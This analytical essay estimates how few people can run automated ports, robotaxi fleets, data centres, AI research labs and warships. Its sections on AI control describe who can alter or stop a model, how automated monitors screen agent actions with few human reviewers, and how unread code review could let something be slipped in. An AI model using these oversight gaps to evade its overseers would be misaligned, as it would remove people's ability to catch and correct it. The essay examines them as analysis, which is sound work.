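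A span of three or four is small for an automated machine. By the fan-out formula, a span of four means a crane runs alone for only three minutes for each minute of attention. Many of these cranes still need a person to guide a container through the last few inches onto a truck, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. This is one likely reason for the small span, since these cranes need help with every truck, not only when something goes wrong.

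The operator of an automated terminal at Qingdao in China claims a much bigger saving. It told India Seatrade News, in *Qingdao automated container terminal starts operations*, that its terminal of nearly 200 machines can run with 80 percent fewer on-site staff than a traditional one. The figure covers only on-site staff, and the former equipment operators now work in remote control rooms. A terminal that kept 20 of its 100 quay and yard workers in place and moved 30 to control rooms could report an 80 percent cut in on-site staff, although its total staff had fallen by only half.

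The Fujian Provincial Government reports a similar figure for a terminal at Xiamen, where automating the yard cut "frontline" personnel by 70 percent. Some jobs moved indoors there too. A crane operator works with a joystick a few hundred metres from the machines, and the clerks who record containers watch them through cameras.

Qingdao may still have cut more jobs than the textbook estimate. If driverless vehicles also made the four swingmen unnecessary, only four posts per quay crane would remain, a cut of 76 to 79 percent. Without a list of the posts at Qingdao, we cannot tell how much of the 80 percent reduction came from eliminating jobs and how much from relocating workers.

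A terminal also needs mechanics, planners, gate clerks, and workers who latch and unlatch containers and lash them to the ship. The table leaves them all out. Qingdao's percentage comes with no breakdown, so it could include or exclude any of them. Omitting the mechanics is particularly serious because some of the port companies GAO interviewed said automated equipment may need maintenance more often.

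Yangshan Phase IV in Shanghai, the largest automated container terminal in the world, has 29 quay cranes, 121 yard cranes and 155 driverless vehicles. In 2025 it handled more than 8 million twenty-foot containers or their equivalent, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency*. Its headcount does not seem to be public, so the staffing figures here are estimates. At three or four yard cranes per supervisor, it would need 30 to 40 supervisors on each shift. If each quay crane has one remote operator, 60 to 70 people could control all the cranes at a time. With 4.9 employees per round-the-clock post, the terminal would need 290 to 340 employees to cover these posts. A conventional terminal with 29 quay cranes would need 232 tractor drivers on each shift, in addition to its crane operators.

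Yangshan's operators can steer cranes from more than 100 kilometres away, and in 2022 the Xiamen terminal demonstrated remote control from Beijing, 1,700 kilometres away. A country could therefore pool the crane operators of several ports in one building. That would reduce waiting and probably the number of operators, but without a second control room, a fire or a broken connection could stop all the ports at once.

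### The dispute in Los Angeles and Long Beach

The best-known dispute over how much work automation removes concerns the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In *Someone Else's Ocean*, a study paid for by the dockworkers' union, the ILWU, Flaming and Burns (2022) calculated that automation eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs at two automated terminals in each of 2020 and 2021, according to the public broadcaster GBH (2022). Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, in a study paid for by employers, found that paid hours at the two automated terminals had risen by 31.5 percent since 2015, more than twice the increase at the conventional terminals. They wrote that automation at the two ports "has added work", according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

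Both findings can be true, because they use different comparisons. Nacht and Henry compared hours with those in an earlier year. Flaming and Burns counted lost work, although no union dockworker was laid off, so their figure makes sense only as a comparison with the work conventional terminals would have needed. Suppose a terminal's cargo grows by 80 percent while automation cuts the hours of work per container by 27 percent. Paid hours rise by about 31 percent, since 1.8 × 0.73 is 1.31. They would have risen by 80 percent without automation. (The 80 and 27 percent are invented to show the arithmetic.)

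The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), which the California legislature commissioned, cites employers' data showing that container volume at the two ports rose by more than 30 percent between 2015 and 2021. The union workforce grew by 11.2 percent, so the number of workers per container fell by at least 14 percent. Automation can't explain all of the fall, because only three of the twelve terminals had any automated cargo-handling equipment by early 2024. Some of it may reflect people working longer hours during the pandemic cargo surge.

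The studies would be easier to reconcile if anyone knew how much cargo would have come without automation. If the new equipment let the ports handle ships that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, some of the 572 jobs a year in the union's total would never have existed, which favours the employers' case. If the automated terminals instead took cargo from their conventional neighbours, part of the growth in their paid hours was work that other dockworkers lost, which favours the union's. Neither the union's total nor the employers' percentage shows which possibility is closer to the truth.

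Layoffs are also a poor measure of the effect on workers. Registered union members had guaranteed base wages even when there was no work. More than 10,000 "casual" dockworkers get shifts according to demand, and many hope to work enough hours to register. A fall in demand would probably affect them first, giving them fewer shifts and a longer wait to register.

Hours worked per container are a better guide to the minimum crew than total paid hours. A terminal that doubles its cargo with the same workforce could handle its old volume with about half of those workers. Terminals may also employ more people than the work requires because some union contracts set a minimum number of workers.

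Evidence on the performance of automated terminals is mixed. Nacht and Henry found that automated terminals had processed containers twice as quickly as conventional ones since 2019. But two of the terminal operators GAO interviewed, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower after several years. Other companies told GAO that automated cranes could stack containers more densely and with fewer moves, so a terminal could process containers faster overall even if each machine worked more slowly. GAO did not find enough data or published studies to draw broad conclusions. The UCLA researchers found that both terminal operators and union representatives doubted the efficiency gains.

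GAO heard complaints that rain or fog can blind the cameras and sensors of a crane that a person in the cab could still operate, and that situations the automation can't handle reduce output until somebody steps in. A terminal that keeps only the crew it needs in good weather will lose more output in bad weather.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, reports many more machines per person than any port does. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

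The number of moving cars per assistant is smaller. Waymo's cars together drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour in city traffic, about 1,600 were driving at a time, or 23 per assistant. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock would take about 340 employees. They are a small part of the workforce behind the fleet, which also includes mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who prepare the cars at depots.

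Waymo's assistants can handle so many cars because they answer requests for help instead of watching the cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of assistants. One of them answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. The car stays in control and can reject the advice. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant has answered. About half the assistants work in the Philippines, and a more senior team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies.

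Remote driving reduces staffing far less. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated 125 remote drivers replacing 250 truck drivers. The savings came from the time between trips, when a remote driver could switch to another truck instead of waiting with the first. A moving truck still needs one person's full attention, so the fan-out during driving is 1.

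At the other extreme, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that a car would need five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's system disengaged in California in 2018. Putting those numbers into the fan-out formula gives a span of nearly 4,800 cars, around 200 times Waymo's 23.

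Disengagements are probably much rarer than requests for advice, which can be as minor as checking whether a car is clean. If a request takes an assistant 30 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, 23 cars per assistant means each car needs an answer about every 23 minutes. That is a guess, because Waymo does not publish the rate. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often people help their vehicles, and all of them refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told him that requests per mile had fallen as its software improved, so each assistant may well cover more cars now.

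An assistant who sees a car for only a few seconds may also misjudge the scene. Markey's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. An error rate that is tolerable for one car can matter a lot when each assistant advises dozens.

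Remote assistants can fall behind when many cars request help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests arrived faster than assistants could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

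Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed to pictures of waiting robotaxis blocking one another, so that staff might have to free them in a particular order. A queueing model that treats each car as a separate customer would leave this out. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

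Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This lets each person watch more cars because it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service if necessary. Both companies can keep a small crew because a taxi can park until somebody is free to help. San Francisco could manage without robotaxis for a while, but a water or power company with as many machines per operator might not be able to shut them down while staff worked through the requests for help.

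## The people who run data centres and AI models

AI that runs a port or a power station needs computers to run on. Most of these computers are in data centres, buildings that supply thousands of them with electricity and cooling. An economy that relied on AI would need people to keep the data centres working and others to look after the AI models, the trained programs that run on the computers. The first group is much easier to count.

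### Fifty people in a building

Northern Virginia has 13 percent of the world's reported data centre capacity, more than twice as much as Beijing, the next largest market, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. Industry representatives told the commission that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centres have one for every 650.

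If it takes 4.9 employees to keep one post filled around the clock, a staff of 50 means about ten people are in the building on average, with more on a weekday and fewer at night.

About half of the 50 are employees, including facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff. The others are contractors who work there full time, such as electricians, pipefitters and guards. Some owners rent space to 20 or more companies, whose own staff maintain their computers while the owner provides power, cooling and security. The ten people on duty may therefore work for several employers, and quite possibly none of them controls everything in the building.

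Much of the physical work is maintenance. A data centre has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that staff replace as they break, and companies typically replace the computers every five years. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over. Most of the companies that JLARC interviewed had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, and nearly all of those outages lasted only a few hours. Bainbridge's worry about unpractised crews applies here too, although regular test runs of the generators must help.

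The computing needs hardly anyone on site. Engineers can install software, restart a computer or move work away from a faulty one over the network, from another city or country. Replacing a broken server requires someone in the building, but it can often wait because other servers can do the work. If 5 percent of working servers failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, 86 percent would still be running after three years. Cooling failures are more urgent, since one can overheat a whole hall of working servers. A minimum crew for a few months might therefore consist mostly of electricians and cooling mechanics.

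Replacing servers also looks like the easiest job to give to a robot, because servers come in standard sizes and sit in identical racks. But a data centre could leave this job undone for a while more easily than any other. A robot that did all of it would replace only some of the 25 or so employees and none of the electricians, pipefitters and guards.

### One state, five counts

Estimates of how many people work in Virginia's data centres differ by a factor of eleven. JLARC reports an average of 4,400 direct employees in the financial years 2021 to 2023, and more than 8,000 workers, including contractors, in 2023. Reid, in *New NVTC Report on Data Center Impact on Virginia's Economy*, gives the figure of the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a business association, as 12,140 operational workers in 2023. George Mason University (2022) put the number at over 13,000. PwC's *Economic Contributions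 of Data Centers in the United States* (2026) counts 49,000 direct jobs in 2024.

Virginia's data centres use about 5,050 megawatts, which gives the following ratios:

| Count | Workers | Workers per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| JLARC, employees only | 4,400 | 0.9 |
| JLARC, with contractors | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Technology Council, from Reid | 12,140 | 2.4 |
| George Mason University | 13,000 | 2.6 |
| PwC | 49,000 | 9.7 |

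The power figure is a forecast of peak demand in 2024, but the first four headcounts are from earlier years, when the data centres used less power. So those four ratios are probably a little low.

The figures in the middle of the table are fairly easy to explain. Virginia has over 63 million square feet of data centres, and at one worker per 5,000 square feet they would employ about 12,600 people, close to the Technology Council's and the university's figures. JLARC's own estimate is a third lower. Some of the floor space opened after the 2023 headcount, and some buildings may not have been full yet. The "typical" building that companies described to JLARC may also have more staff than the average one.

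PwC's number is so high because the study defines the industry by what people do rather than where they work. It counts everyone in an official industry category that covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. It also counts part of the workforce of neighbouring IT industries, according to how much of their output PwC classes as data centre services. PwC includes part-time and self-employed workers, but leaves construction companies, utilities and equipment makers out of its direct jobs. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, commissioned the study.

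Many of these people may never enter a data centre. PwC counts 818,160 jobs in California and 201,100 in Virginia, including those at suppliers and at the businesses where these workers spend their wages. Yet Northern Virginia has nearly three times the data-centre capacity of any other American market. California's much bigger economy explains part of the difference, but PwC's job counts also seem to depend more on where IT workers are than on where servers are.

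Neither study counts exactly the people needed to run Virginia's data centres. JLARC's count leaves out remote operators, such as an engineer in Seattle who can shut down computers in Virginia. PwC's count would include that engineer, but in Washington state's total, along with the accountants and sales staff of every web hosting company. If remote engineers are included, the number needed is presumably between 8,000 and 49,000, and the two studies don't provide enough detail to narrow that range.

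The choice of boundary matters even more on a larger scale. About 80 percent of Virginia's industry is in three northern counties, so they should have about 6,400 of the 8,000 site workers. If 6,400 people can run 13 percent of the world's reported capacity, about 49,000 could run all of it. PwC's figure for Virginia alone happens to be the same. Data centres elsewhere tend to be in smaller markets and may need more people per megawatt, so 49,000 is more likely too low than too high.

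### The largest sites

A typical data centre once needed only a few megawatts, but new ones can need more than 100. Companies are also putting several buildings on one campus, and some campuses exceed 1,000 megawatts. AI is part of the reason, because its chips draw more power than ordinary processors.

JLARC's figures suggest that a 1,000-megawatt campus would employ between 500 and 1,600 people. It would employ 1,600 if staffing rose in proportion to power, at 1.6 workers per megawatt. But Virginia's data centres use an average of only 80 watts per square foot, or 20 megawatts for a building of 250,000 square feet. If an AI company fitted 100 megawatts into a building of that size and still employed 50 people there, the campus would have ten buildings and 500 workers, about 100 of them on site at a time.

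The lower figure fits the refinery data better, since tripling the size of a unit increased the number of posts by only about 60 percent. But five times as much power in the same space means five times as much heat to remove, and probably more cooling equipment to repair. Even 1,600 people would be a small crew for a site that uses as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

### Builders outnumber operators

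Building a data centre takes 12 to 18 months, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. JLARC doesn't give an average workforce, but if it is half the peak over 15 months, construction takes about 940 person-years. A staff of 50 would take almost 19 years to do that much work.

Building and equipping data centres in Virginia supported about 35,000 direct jobs a year, about 28,000 in construction and 7,000 in making and installing IT equipment. That is more than four times the 8,000 people who operate the data centres. The ratio would be even higher if it included the people who make the servers, nearly all of whom work outside the state.

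According to PwC, jobs supported by the industry's capital spending rose by 56 percent nationally between 2023 and 2024, while its direct employment hardly changed. A George Mason University (2026) brief calls the finished data centre "deliberately low-labor" and warns that quoting only the construction jobs or only the operating jobs is misleading.

If the industry stopped growing, it could do without most of its construction workers. Companies built over a quarter of Virginia's data-centre floor space in 2022 and 2023, or about an eighth per year. If a data centre lasts 30 years, which is a guess, companies would have to replace one-thirtieth of the floor space each year. That is 27 percent of the recent pace and would take about 7,500 of the 28,000 construction workers. An industry that wasn't growing might therefore need nearly as many people to rebuild its data centres as to run them.

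### Who can change or stop a model

A data centre's staff can stop the computers in their own building, but they can't normally change the model that runs on them, and the same model may be running in other buildings. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets through training. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, given enough computers. A person who can replace the weights in use can change the model's behaviour for all its users at once.

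Control is often divided between companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the American data centre industry, and each runs some buildings itself and rents others. The landlord looks after the power and cooling in some of the rented buildings. A model could therefore depend on a landlord who can cut the electricity, a cloud company that can shut down the servers, and a developer that can retrain or withdraw the model. Any of the three can stop the model at that site, but only the developer could ordinarily alter it. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model completely.

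No leading developer appears to publish how many of its employees can copy the weights, start a training run, release a new version or switch a model off. These are likely to be different groups, and a total would be hard to interpret without knowing the company's rules. Suppose 200 employees could each replace a model's weights alone. A thief, a saboteur or an ambitious boss would need only one of them. If every change required approval from two of the 200, the boss would need two, and the other 198 might notice. The number of employees with access gives some indication of how hard it would be to keep the change secret, but the number of required approvals determines how many people have to cooperate.

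Giving many people access also has advantages. If only three people know how to restore a model after a failure, an illness and a resignation could leave only one. The same trade-off exists in control rooms, where the people who could misuse a system are also the backup staff who keep it running.

A much smaller group has the right to give these employees orders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its structure in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and can remove most of the board's directors. So the founders can outvote all the other shareholders but can't choose most of the board on their own. Neither the founders nor the trustees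 need access to the weights. They depend on staff to carry out their decisions, and on AI for a growing share of that work.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its work AI does. The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into production, and engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share passed 90 percent in September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's stock market filing.

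A rise from eight times to 45 times in one quarter is hard to accept as a measure of useful work. Claude may have started to write much longer code, or the two figures may count different things. The 45-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 90 percent figure for Claude's share of the code. If people wrote the remaining 10 percent, each engineer would be writing four and a half times as much code by hand as in a full working day in 2024. Claude's share by volume is probably well above 90 percent. It would be about 98 percent if engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024.

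In July 2026, when the figure was still eight, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out what it meant for research (Kwa, 2026). Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But if the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose, then under every economic model he tried, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with him on this.

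The rest of the job limits the gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. The law comes from computing and concerns what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Suppose an engineer spends 60 percent of the day writing code and 40 percent deciding what to write and checking it. If AI made the writing 45 times faster, the engineer would finish the whole job only 2.4 times faster. Even instant writing would raise this only to 2.5. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this problem when human review of the code became the new bottleneck.

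Engineers can't still be reviewing each other's code the way they used to. If a colleague needed half an hour to check one engineer's daily code in 2024, checking 45 times as much would take more than 22 hours. Either people now skim most of the code, or they leave much of the checking to AI. An engineer who approves a change without reading it is formally in control of it, but is unlikely to catch a mistake or something a colleague has told the AI to slip in.

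Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not expect the number of engineers to fall for now. If Claude writes 90 percent of the code, he said, "you need just as many software engineers", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). They can edit, write the hardest 10 percent of the code or supervise a group of AI models. This is plausible for a company that is trying to grow quickly and can use any extra output. A company that wanted only the same output as in 2024 might not need them all.

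### Research led by Claude

Writing code is only one part of developing a model. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes a set of indicators to track the rest. One of them rates each kind of research work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale starts with no AI involvement and rises through AI assisting, collaborating and leading to AI working without people. AI leads when it does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises.

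Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to an account of the results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

To get these numbers, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the rating. The result could therefore be too high if the AI overestimated its own contribution. The 26 percent also doesn't translate directly into jobs, because a category that Claude leads may have previously taken staff a lot of time or very little, and someone still has to supervise the work.

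The same account gives a better idea of how little human supervision there can be. In August, Anthropic's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on its computer systems) made more than a billion decisions, or nearly 400 every second. An automatic monitor checked actions before the agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Other software reviewed the agents' work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and sent the 50 or so most urgent to people.

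If reading a transcript takes an hour, one or two employees can review 50 a week. Each supervises far more than a Waymo assistant, who covers 23 moving cars, but the comparison makes the software look better than it should. Waymo's cars send a request for help when their software is uncertain, whereas these reviewers are looking for actions that an agent may not have identified as a problem. They also see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so finding problems depends almost entirely on how well the software ranks the transcripts. Engineers who work with the agents every day presumably catch some problems too.

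### Faster research and smaller teams

METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff studied internal test results, computing power and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

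The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

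A doubling of progress would imply a much larger effect on each researcher, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model improves partly because its developer trains it with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally:

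rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

In Cotra's formula, making research two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are encouragingly close, but this isn't strong evidence, since people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them and Cotra's formula is deliberately simple.

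If AI makes each researcher ten times as fast, which is how Cotra describes the gain, a company could in principle get as much labour from 100 researchers as it got from 1,000 without AI. But those 100 may lack skills that were spread among the 1,000. The easier ideas have also already been found, so the same amount of labour would produce slower progress than it used to.

A country that kept using its existing models would not need most of the research. It would still need people to keep the models running, repair faults, respond to attacks, and retrain a model when the world had changed too much for it. These people could be a small part of an AI company's payroll, as operations staff are at NESO. It is harder to say how long the country could go without new models, especially if its enemies kept improving theirs.

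For now, choosing what to work on is the clearest case of work that AI leaves to people. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says staff still set the goal of an engineering task but no longer have to supply the method. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it was much weaker at judging which goals were worth pursuing.

That may not last long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses only a few months of data, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the evidence most needed for such a forecast.

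If Todd is roughly right, the people who remain will mostly choose goals and approve results. Today, an executive who wants a model to behave differently needs researchers to design the change, engineers to make it and others to test it, and any of them can object or tell someone outside the company. If AI did those jobs, the executive would need only the people who can authorise a training run and a release. How many people that is depends on the company's rules.

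## Suppliers, contractors and the training of replacements

A site can employ fewer people without reducing the work needed to run it if it hires contractors for repairs, buys parts from suppliers and has outsiders train its staff. Its payroll shrinks, but as many people as before may be keeping it running. The US Navy did this deliberately with a class of warship, and congressional auditors tracked the results for more than a decade, so we can see unusually clearly who took over the work.

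### A warship for 40 sailors

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship for shallow coastal waters. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, compared with about 170 on a frigate and about 250 on a destroyer, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014). The crew would include no administrative staff and do little maintenance at sea. Contractors would do most of the preventive maintenance in port.

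The figure of 40 did not include everyone on board. GAO reported in 2010 that another 15 sailors would typically run the equipment for a particular mission, such as hunting mines, and 23 would fly and look after the aircraft, for a total of 78.

In March 2013 the Navy sent the first ship, USS Freedom, to Singapore for ten months. Internal studies had warned that a crew of 40 would be overworked, so the Navy added ten sailors. The crew still averaged about six hours of sleep a day instead of the Navy standard of eight, which was no more than crews of 40 had slept. The crew managed only with help from contractors who sailed with the ship and from the 19-member mission crew, whose skills happened to match the core crew's. Sailors in the engineering department told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without the contractors. A mine-hunting crew would have been less useful, since only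 three or four of its 20 positions overlapped with the core crew's.

More contractors flew in for maintenance when Freedom returned to Singapore. About 30 worked on the ship during a five-day stop every 25 days, and 60 to 70 during a two-week stop every 120 days. Four short stops and one long one add up to roughly 1,500 days of contractors' work in 120 days, the equivalent of 12 or 13 people working every day. The visiting contractors therefore added about a quarter to the working hours of the core crew of 50. But a dozen extra sailors probably couldn't have replaced them, because 60 or 70 visitors can bring more specialities than a dozen people can learn.

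Moving work ashore also created new work for the crew. The contractors were often different people each month, and sailors had to teach them the job and sometimes repair what they had broken. In sensitive parts of the ship, sailors had to watch while contractors changed batteries or cleaned filters. Freedom spent 58 percent of the deployment in port in Singapore, partly because of breakdowns, while other ships in the region typically spent about 20 percent in port.

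The Navy depended on manufacturers too. It had planned for contractors to do the maintenance, so it never bought the technical documents for many of the ship's systems, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021). Manufacturers often had too few technicians when the same system needed work on several ships. Officials met weekly to discuss who was available to repair the combining gear, which joins the power of different engines. In another case the manufacturer had no procedure for fixing a broken part, so the Navy took a replacement from another ship.

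In October 2020 a Navy team found that the ships had been fit for a mission only 46 percent of the time. Their small crews don't fully explain this, because corroded waterjets and faulty gears would have been problems for a crew of 200 too. But a larger crew with the right manuals could have done more of the repairs itself.

The Navy gradually put people back on board. A 2016 review led to a crew of 70. With the 23 aviators, there were 93 people on board, according to USNI News (2016), or 19 percent more than the 78 in the earlier plan. The 75 percent increase from the original crew of 40 to 70 overstates the change because the Navy had merged the core crew, by then 50, with the mission crew, as GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) explains.

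Navy Times (2023) reported that more than 90 sailors were crewing each Freedom-type ship by November 2023. This figure may be the same total of 93, with the 23 aviators already included, because a 2013 study put the limit at 98 berths and adding them to 90 sailors would exceed it.

The number of crews matters as much as their size. The Navy first planned three crews for every two ships, then switched to two crews per ship, which alternated every four or five months. Two crews of 70 make 140 sailors per ship, not far below the 170 on a frigate. In May 2024 the Navy told GAO that it had moved to one larger crew per ship, big enough to do the maintenance. So a ship can have more sailors on board while the Navy employs fewer for it.

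It was also doubtful that the ships saved money. GAO estimated that a Littoral Combat Ship cost an average of $79 million a year over its life, compared with $54 million for a frigate. The Defense Department objected that the records for older ships left out some costs, but its own estimate of the lifetime cost of operating and supporting 35 Littoral Combat Ships rose from $38 billion in 2011 to more than $60 billion in 2018.

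### From 100 million to a billion

The Navy's manufacturers have suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. In *Insufficient Data* (2010), the science fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it would take to maintain the present level of technology if one followed the chain to its end. He wanted to know whether a colony on Mars could ever support itself.

He put the upper bound at about one billion people, roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, which together made nearly everything a modern economy uses. His lower bound was 100 million. He reasoned that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and that a modern society also has to extract and refine everything from crude oil to rare metals, and run universities to replace its experts. Nobody can maintain an airliner with only the tools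 and skills on board, the way a crew could maintain a ship in the early 19th century.

Stross's figure of 100 million people is an informed guess, which he did not reach by adding up specialities. If about half of a population works, 100 million people would be enough to staff 100 sectors the size of his aviation industry, but he gives no reason to think that 100 is the right number of sectors. The estimate is useful mainly for its reasoning about training.

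The economist Tyler Cowen considered the upper bound on the number of people needed in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). He guessed that one billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15 percent poorer in a world on their own, because poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports. If the population had as large a share of poor people as the real world does, he thought many more than a billion would be needed to maintain current living standards.

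In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), bases that figure on the OECD, the club of industrial countries. In the late 20th century its members produced almost everything they needed apart from some raw materials, and their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980. He makes a second estimate from the United States, whose population he rounds up to 400 million. Because trade is only about 20 percent of American output, he adds 100 million people abroad to produce what Americans import and another 100 million to supply those producers, for a total of 600 million.

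Research wouldn't need many people. *Will Fewer Kids mean Fewer Scientists* (Crooked Timber, 2025) uses Google Scholar profiles to estimate that the world has roughly three million active researchers, which would be 0.3 percent of a population of one billion.

The OECD example is good evidence that a billion people were enough for the technology of 1980, but weaker evidence about today's technology, since the most advanced chips now come from a few factories that rely on suppliers on several continents. The American estimate is weak because it measures dependence on other countries by the value of trade, and a cheap part can stop an expensive machine, as the Navy found. An economy that makes 80 percent of what it uses, by value, may be unable to run without the other 20 percent.

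These figures also cover whole populations, including children and pensioners. Stross's 100 million people would include perhaps 50 million workers. That is still far more than any count of people at the controls, because Stross and Quiggin include everyone who feeds, teaches and supplies the specialists, and everyone who makes the goods those people buy.

### Twenty newcomers a year

Stross illustrated the need for training with a niche of 500 experts, which has to train about 20 newcomers a year. The implied career is 25 years, since 500 ÷ 25 is 20. He added that the niche also needs future trainers and an allowance for people who drop out. If N is the number of experts, C the length of a career and d the share of trainees who drop out, the number who must start each year is

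starters = N / (C × (1 − d)).

Suppose a fifth drop out. Then 25 people have to start each year. If training takes five years and those who leave do so near the end, about 125 are in training at any time, and at one teacher for every ten trainees they need 12 or 13 teachers. The niche of 500 has become nearly 640 people. (Only the 500 and the 20 are Stross's.)

The number of young people limits how many specialist niches a country can fill. With a lifespan of 80 years and a stable population, a country of 100 million has about 1.25 million people in each year of age. At 25 starters per niche, that is enough for 50,000 niches if every young person enters one. A country of one million could fill only 500. A much smaller country could therefore keep modern technology only if each niche needed far fewer people, or if one person could cover several niches.

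AI and automation might make it possible to run a specialist niche with far fewer experts, but small niches are fragile. Suppose automation cuts a niche from 500 experts to 50, of whom two leave in an average year. If they leave independently of each other, five or more, a tenth of the total, will leave in about one year out of 20. At the same average rate of departure, it is practically impossible for a niche of 500 to lose a tenth of its experts in a year. The small niche also takes on only two or three new people a year, and it may be hard to find teachers for a class of that size. It could train spare people in good years, but then it would no longer be as small as planned.

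### Why 110 people might be enough on Mars

Jean-Marc Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) gives a much lower figure, 110 people. In his model, a settlement is viable if the settlers have at least as much working time each year as they need for survival.

Sharing is what makes larger groups more viable. Ten people need ten times as much food as one person, but they may need only one oxygen plant, and the hours spent building and repairing it are divided among them. In a simplified version, each settler has c hours a year for work and spends a of them on needs that grow with every extra person. The shared equipment takes F hours a year, however many people use it. The smallest viable number is

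n = F / (c − a).

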